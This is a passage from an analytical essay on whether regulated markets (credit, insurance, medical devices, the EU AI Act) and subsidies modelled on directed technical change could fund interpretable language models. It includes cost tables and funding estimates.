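American state laws generally forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. For products such as car insurance, companies usually have to file their rates and the rules behind them. The traditional filing is a table of multipliers. If a base premium is $600 and the multipliers for age, region and mileage are 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9, the customer pays about $772. Regulators can read the table as easily as a scorecard. Companies often fit it with a generalized linear model, a relative of logistic regression.

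Insurance pricing is closer to a real niche for interpretable models than credit is, because an official has to review the price formula itself. But an insurer can privately use an opaque model to find which customers are risky, then file the results as a table. The public formula is then readable, but much of the research goes into the opaque model. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside data targets unfair discrimination, which a company can test for without a readable model.

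The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices mainly on evidence that they are safe and effective for their stated purpose. It has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images, where neural networks are standard. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked makers to describe a model's inputs, outputs and performance to users, which they can do without understanding how the model works internally.

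American law does reward interpretability in one case. A 2016 act exempts some software that advises doctors from the FDA's medical device rules if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A risk score that doctors can add up by hand easily meets this condition. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so it does not help designers of interpretable image classifiers. Experience with those classifiers would be more useful for building language models than experience with risk scores, because both the classifiers and language models are neural networks.

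### The European rules and their delays

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing creditworthiness and some uses in insurance. Article 13 requires these systems to come with instructions and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions about them and the main elements of those decisions. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that this right applies even when a person makes the final decision with the AI's help.

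Neither article requires a model that people can read. A lender could probably satisfy Article 86 by describing how it used a score and which facts mattered most, and a post-hoc method can provide that description. Courts or technical standards might later require such explanations to reflect the model's calculation accurately, which would favour readable designs.

That will take time, because in July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI, including Article 13. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the standards and guidelines were not ready. The postponed rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit, recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

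Article 86 was not delayed, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the delayed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can use the right yet. The amended text in *AI Act Documents* also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs an opaque credit model in 2027 could therefore keep it for years. This gives banks an incentive to buy before the rules begin and reduces demand for readable models afterwards.

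### Whether the niche could pay for language models

FICO, whose scores most large American lenders use, had revenue of about $2 billion in its 2025 financial year, including its software business. If sellers of interpretable AI had the same revenue and spent a tenth of it each year on the extra compute needed to make one language model interpretable, they would have $200 million for it. For a model that would normally cost $300 million to train, that would let them use up to about 1.7 times the usual compute. That might be enough for a concept layer like Steerling's, but not nearly enough for a weight-sparse network.

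Most of that revenue would come from models for tables, however, and their makers have no obvious reason to spend it on language models. Their tools also do not carry over well. CORELS and RiskSLIM search for the best very short model, which does not help with a model that has billions of weights. Steerling does add up contributions as an additive model does, but the difficult part is recognising the concepts in text, which scorecard makers never have to do. Methods are currently moving from language models to tables instead, since the networks that now lead the rankings on tabular data are transformers.

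The best evidence of a niche for interpretable language models would be sales, such as a bank paying more for a model with a concept layer than for an equally capable opaque one. Guide Labs' tests of Steerling show what the model can do, but they don't show whether a regulated company would pay for it. None of the credit, insurance or medical rules described here requires companies to buy such a model, and the lender's system described earlier works without one.

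Regulators could create demand for interpretable language models by changing the rules. Ashford and Hall (2018) criticise early advocates of niche management for rejecting regulation as a way to force technical change, even though some of them had once acknowledged its power. An effective rule would have to require explanations that come from the model's own calculation, for decisions the model itself makes. Lenders could still comply by returning to scorecards for those decisions, which would protect the existing niche for scorecards without creating one for interpretable language models.

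## How large a subsidy would tip research, and for how long?

Regulated markets alone are unlikely to pay for interpretable language models, so tipping research towards them would probably take a subsidy from a government or a foundation. Economists have worked out how large a subsidy must be in a similar case, the competition between clean and dirty energy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) finds that a temporary subsidy can move research to clean technology permanently if it is large enough to overcome the dirty technology's head start. The same formula can be used with figures for AI, but some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

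### How scientists choose a field

The model has a clean sector, a dirty sector and a fixed number of scientists. In each period, every scientist picks a sector and tries to improve a machine there. A scientist who succeeds makes the machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for one period. Because improvements are percentages, each one builds on the quality that earlier scientists reached.

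The profit a scientist can expect depends on three things:

- Quality: the same percentage improvement is worth more on a better machine.
- Price: the lagging sector produces less, so its output sells for more.
- Market size: a sector with more workers buys more machines.

In this model, the higher price of clean energy exactly makes up for its worse machines. If dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, clean energy costs 59% more with the values that Acemoglu and colleagues use. But customers buy mostly dirty energy, so the clean sector employs only 40% as many people as the dirty sector, and a scientist there can expect only 40% as much profit.

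The size of each market depends on how easily customers swap one product for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, e. If clean energy becomes 1% more expensive relative to dirty energy, customers buy about e% less of it relative to dirty energy. When e is above 1, the more advanced sector has the larger market and attracts the scientists. They improve it further, which widens the gap, so a clean sector that starts behind never catches up without a subsidy.

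### The threshold

Let G be the quality gap (2 if the leading sector's machines are twice as good) and a the share of income that goes on machines. If innovation is equally easy in both sectors, the threshold follows in three steps:

1. Profit in the lagging sector, as a fraction of profit in the leading one, is 1 / G^((1 − a)(e − 1)).
2. A subsidy adds q dollars to every dollar of profit in the lagging sector, which multiplies that fraction by 1 + q.
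3. Scientists switch when the result is greater than 1, so the subsidy must satisfy 1 + q > G^((1 − a)(e − 1)).

Acemoglu and colleagues set a at 1/3 and try e at 3 and at 10, so the exponent is 4/3 or 6.

| Quality gap | q needed if e = 3 | q needed if e = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.9 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 63 |
| 10 | 20.5 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 463 | about 1 trillion |

The exact threshold in the paper is somewhat higher, because a scientist who considers switching alone has to allow for the progress the others will make in that period. For close substitutes, this adjustment multiplies 1 + q by (1 + g)^((1 − a)(e − 1) − 1), where g is the leading sector's growth in one period. With growth of 10% per five-year period, a twofold gap needs a q of 1.6 instead of 1.5 when e is 3, and about 102 instead of 63 when e is 10. The simple formula is good enough for moderate substitutes but underestimates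 the threshold for very close ones.

The huge values of q look worse than they are because they are multiples of a tiny profit. Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year from work on dense models and a 64th of that, about $16,000, from work on interpretable ones. A q of 63 would add $984,000, and the subsidy would stay below $1 million however large the gap was. A high threshold means that the funder has to pay nearly the whole reward, which for 100 researchers would be about $100 million a year, before any spending on compute.

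For AI, the nearest equivalent of the quality gap is the effective-compute penalty. The match is loose, and the penalty may overstate the gap, since a model with a training penalty of 2 needs only about 1.4 times as much compute to run. The value of e is also a guess. A software company can often replace one language model with another by changing a few lines of code, which suggests that e is high for general use. Customers who need to check a model's reasoning will switch less readily, so e should be lower for them.

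When Acemoglu and colleagues compared values of e, they inferred the gap from how much of each kind of energy the world uses instead of holding it fixed. If customers swap easily between clean and dirty energy and still buy some clean energy, clean technology can't be far behind, so the best subsidy in their simulations was smaller and shorter when e was 10. Researchers can measure the penalty of an interpretable model directly, so fixed gaps are the better guide here.

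When e is below 1, the products are complements, and scientists work on the lagging one without any subsidy until it catches up. After that they divide their effort between the two, and a temporary subsidy doesn't change the long-run split. Some uses of interpretable AI look like this. A lender that reads documents with a language model and scores applicants with a scorecard needs both, and sparse models that help to explain dense ones become more useful as dense ones spread. Research on such models could grow for a long time without tipping research as a whole towards them.

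### How long support must last

The subsidy can stop once the lagging sector is slightly ahead, by 2% when e is 3 and by 8% when e is 10. In the paper's example, quality rises by 2% a year in the sector where the scientists work and doesn't change in the other, so a twofold gap takes 35 years to close and a tenfold gap takes 116.

Delay increases both the subsidy needed and the time to catch up, because the gap keeps widening. If the gap widens by 2% a year, a ten-year delay adds ten years to the time needed to catch up. For a gap that starts out twofold, it also raises q from 1.5 to 2.3 when e is 3, and from 63 to about 209 when e is 10. AI moves much faster than 2% a year. If the efficiency of dense models triples in a year while interpretable models stand still, a twofold gap becomes sixfold, and q rises from 1.5 to about 10 even when e is 3.

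Users also have to wait during the switch while the lagging technology catches up. With a twofold gap and e at 3, the paper's formula implies that the economy needs three periods to grow as much as it would otherwise have grown in one. With e at 10, it needs seven. If a government moved most AI researchers to interpretable models, the public would have to accept a similar pause in AI progress, which some people would welcome but most developers would oppose.

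### The other field keeps moving

The model's most important assumption is that the number of scientists is fixed, so everyone who moves to the clean sector leaves the dirty one. A large enough subsidy therefore stops dirty research completely, but a grant for interpretable models would leave dense-model developers with the money to replace anyone who left.

In the model, a sector's quality grows in proportion to the number of scientists in it. If scientists are equally productive in both sectors, the gap closes only when more than half of them work in the lagging one. If interpretable designs had 10% of the researchers, each would have to achieve more than nine times as much as a researcher on dense models to close the gap. The requirement is lower if research has diminishing returns. For example, if progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, nine times as many people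 make only three times as much progress.

People in a young field may also find improvements more easily, as Drori did when he sped up the code for weight-sparse networks. The table shows how much depends on whether this early pace lasts. The middle column follows the energy model, in which the rival technology stops improving, and assumes that the efficiency of interpretable models triples every year. The last column assumes that efficiency triples every year for dense models and quadruples for interpretable ones.

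| Penalty at the start | Dense research stops | Dense research continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5 months | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 16 years |

At $100 million a year for researchers, closing a tenfold gap would cost about $210 million in the first case and $800 million in the second.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that taxing profits in the dirty sector redirects scientists just as well as subsidising the clean one. In AI, a tax on dense models would fit their economic model better than a grant to interpretable projects, because the tax would also take money out of the rival field.

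Market forces do not correct the imbalance, according to Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. In his model, which was inspired by AI, customers and scientists can switch freely between two rival designs, yet more scientists choose whichever design is ahead. If each design has an even chance of advancing and the scientists start evenly divided, his formulas imply that a scientist working on the leading design has 2.2 times the expected return of one working on the other.

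Gans also gives a reason not to subsidise the lagging design. When nobody knows yet which design will turn out to be harmful, a regulator could fund the laggard as a fallback, or it could fund the leader so that its benefits outweigh any harm. For AI, funding the leader would mean improving dense models and accepting that people can't read them. The argument is less convincing if harm grows with an AI system's abilities, which it does not in Gans's main model.

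### Ideas that cross between fields

The energy model also assumes that progress in one sector doesn't help the other. Donald (2025) drops this assumption in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*. He points out that Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car and filling the space with batteries. When a lagging field can borrow ideas in this way, it can progress quickly.

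In his simplest version, dirty technology locks out clean technology without help only if

Φ < h(1 − a)(e − 1)

Φ is the sum of the spillovers in both directions, h measures how slowly returns diminish as a field adds researchers (0.5 corresponds to the square root above), and a is the share of spending that goes on inputs such as fuel. If a 10% advance in either field makes research in the other about 4% more productive, Φ is about 0.8. With h at 0.5, a at 1/3 and e at 3, the right-hand side is 0.67, which is below Φ, so there is no lock-in. With e at 10, the right-hand side is 3, so there is lock-in.

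Donald estimated spillovers from citations between American patents and found them strong enough to prevent lock-in in transport and electricity generation. His model matches the growing market share of clean technology in the 2010s when it includes them, but otherwise wrongly predicts that dirty technology became more entrenched. He concludes that clean energy needs moderate, steady support instead of a large initial push. A carbon price of $51 a ton and a 30% subsidy would nearly double the quality of clean technology relative to dirty, but half of the change would take 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity.

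The absence of lock-in helps interpretable models survive but makes it harder to tip research towards them, because the long-run balance between the two fields then depends on the policies in force. Donald studies permanent policies, but his formula implies that when a subsidy ends, the balance gradually returns to where it was. A temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect only where spillovers are weak enough for lock-in, and in those cases the subsidy must be large.

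Spillovers into interpretable AI are clearly large for some designs. Steerling learned from web text that other people had filtered, and concept-bottleneck image classifiers copy opaque teacher models. Spillovers are smaller for weight-sparse networks, which can't use chips' fastest units or most of the software written for dense networks. Nobody seems to have estimated Φ for AI, although researchers could try Donald's method on citations between papers.

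Neither model includes anything like the extra compute a network needs when it gives up superposition. In the energy model, clean machines can improve without limit and work as well as dirty ones of equal quality. If a fully readable network will always need three times the compute, its designers have to make up that factor of three through other improvements. But most of what they learn about data, optimisers or training schedules would also help dense networks, so these spillovers would keep the gap open.

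### Layers that don't have to win

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that makes dirty machines cleaner without replacing them, like a filter on a chimney. This research doesn't have to catch up with anything, because it benefits from every improvement to the machines. But it needs a permanent subsidy, because a cleaner chimney doesn't make the factory more productive, so nobody has a private reason to improve the filter.

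Steerling's concept layer resembles the filter. When someone trains a better transformer, Guide Labs can add its layer to the same design, just as other developers have added linear attention to existing transformers. The layer can therefore stay close to the best models for as long as someone pays for the extra compute and the research on concepts, and researchers don't have to abandon opaque models. But research has not tipped, because the work would probably stop soon after the funding ended.

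The comparison is a little too pessimistic. A factory can't charge its customers for clean air, because everyone benefits from it, but a company can sell an explanation to the customer who wants one. If enough customers pay, their payments provide the permanent support. A penalty of 1.03 to 1.6 times would add $9 million to $180 million to the cost of training each new $300 million model.

### What kind of subsidy

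The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government support interpretability through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product before it exists. It also suggests that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, and count a system's opacity as part of its cost.

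The memo gives no total, so we can't estimate what gap the whole programme would close, but the buying rule is easier to judge. If an agency added 20% to the notional price of an opaque model, an interpretable one could win at a price up to 20% higher. If prices follow the cost of running a model, that would offset a training penalty of about 1.4, which might be enough for a concept layer but is far too little for a weight-sparse network. The agency would also need a way to rank models by interpretability, which the Federation of American Scientists concedes is hard at present. Most of the uses it describes, such as editing facts in a trained model or blocking attempts to bypass its safety rules, involve working inside existing opaque models. Much of the money could therefore go to post-hoc work that makes dense models more attractive.

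A funder could also subsidize compute, but this can make AI less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race each other and divide their compute between performance and safety. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because that developer can win the race while still being careful. But a subsidy that brings rivals closer together can lead them all to put less of their compute into safety, and helping a developer who is only somewhat more concerned about safety often makes the outcome worse. A funder could reduce this risk by paying only for the extra compute that a readable design needs.

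### What the available money could buy

Guide Labs used about 161,000 hours on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, to pretrain Steerling-8B. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that computing time would cost about $320,000, which a single foundation grant could cover.

Public and philanthropic funds are larger but cover much more than interpretability. Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety research, announced in early 2025 that it planned to give about $40 million for technical safety work on 21 topics. The British government's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research that year with about £15 million, or $20 million. The Shallow Review estimates that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability. If each costs $500,000 a year, that adds $15 million to $30 million annually, but companies pay for much of it. Spending on models that are interpretable by design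 must be a small part of these sums.

If a model normally costs C to train and a funder adds F, the developer can cover a penalty factor of up to 1 + F / C. The table applies this to a model of Steerling's size and to a frontier model that costs $300 million.

| Extra money | Penalty covered at Steerling's size | Penalty covered at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| $320,000, Steerling's own pretraining bill | 2 | 1.001 |
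| $20 million, the British fund | about 64 | 1.07 |
| $40 million, Open Philanthropy's 2025 plan | 126 | 1.13 |
| $300 million, one frontier training run | about 940 | 2 |
| $3 billion, ten frontier training runs | about 9,400 | 11 |

Each figure is for one model and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the model. Even so, the existing funds could pay for almost any design for a model of Steerling's size, including a weight-sparse network at the low end of its estimated penalty. For a frontier model, Open Philanthropy's entire plan would cover a concept layer only if the layer hardly hurt predictions.

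The OpenAI group's hope for one interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3 falls between these extremes. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, four times as many as Steerling, so that much compute would cost about $1.3 million at the price assumed above. A weight-sparse equivalent needing 100 to 1,000 times as much would cost $130 million to $1.3 billion. Better data and training methods since 2020 have probably reduced that cost considerably, so a government or a large foundation might be able to pay for one.
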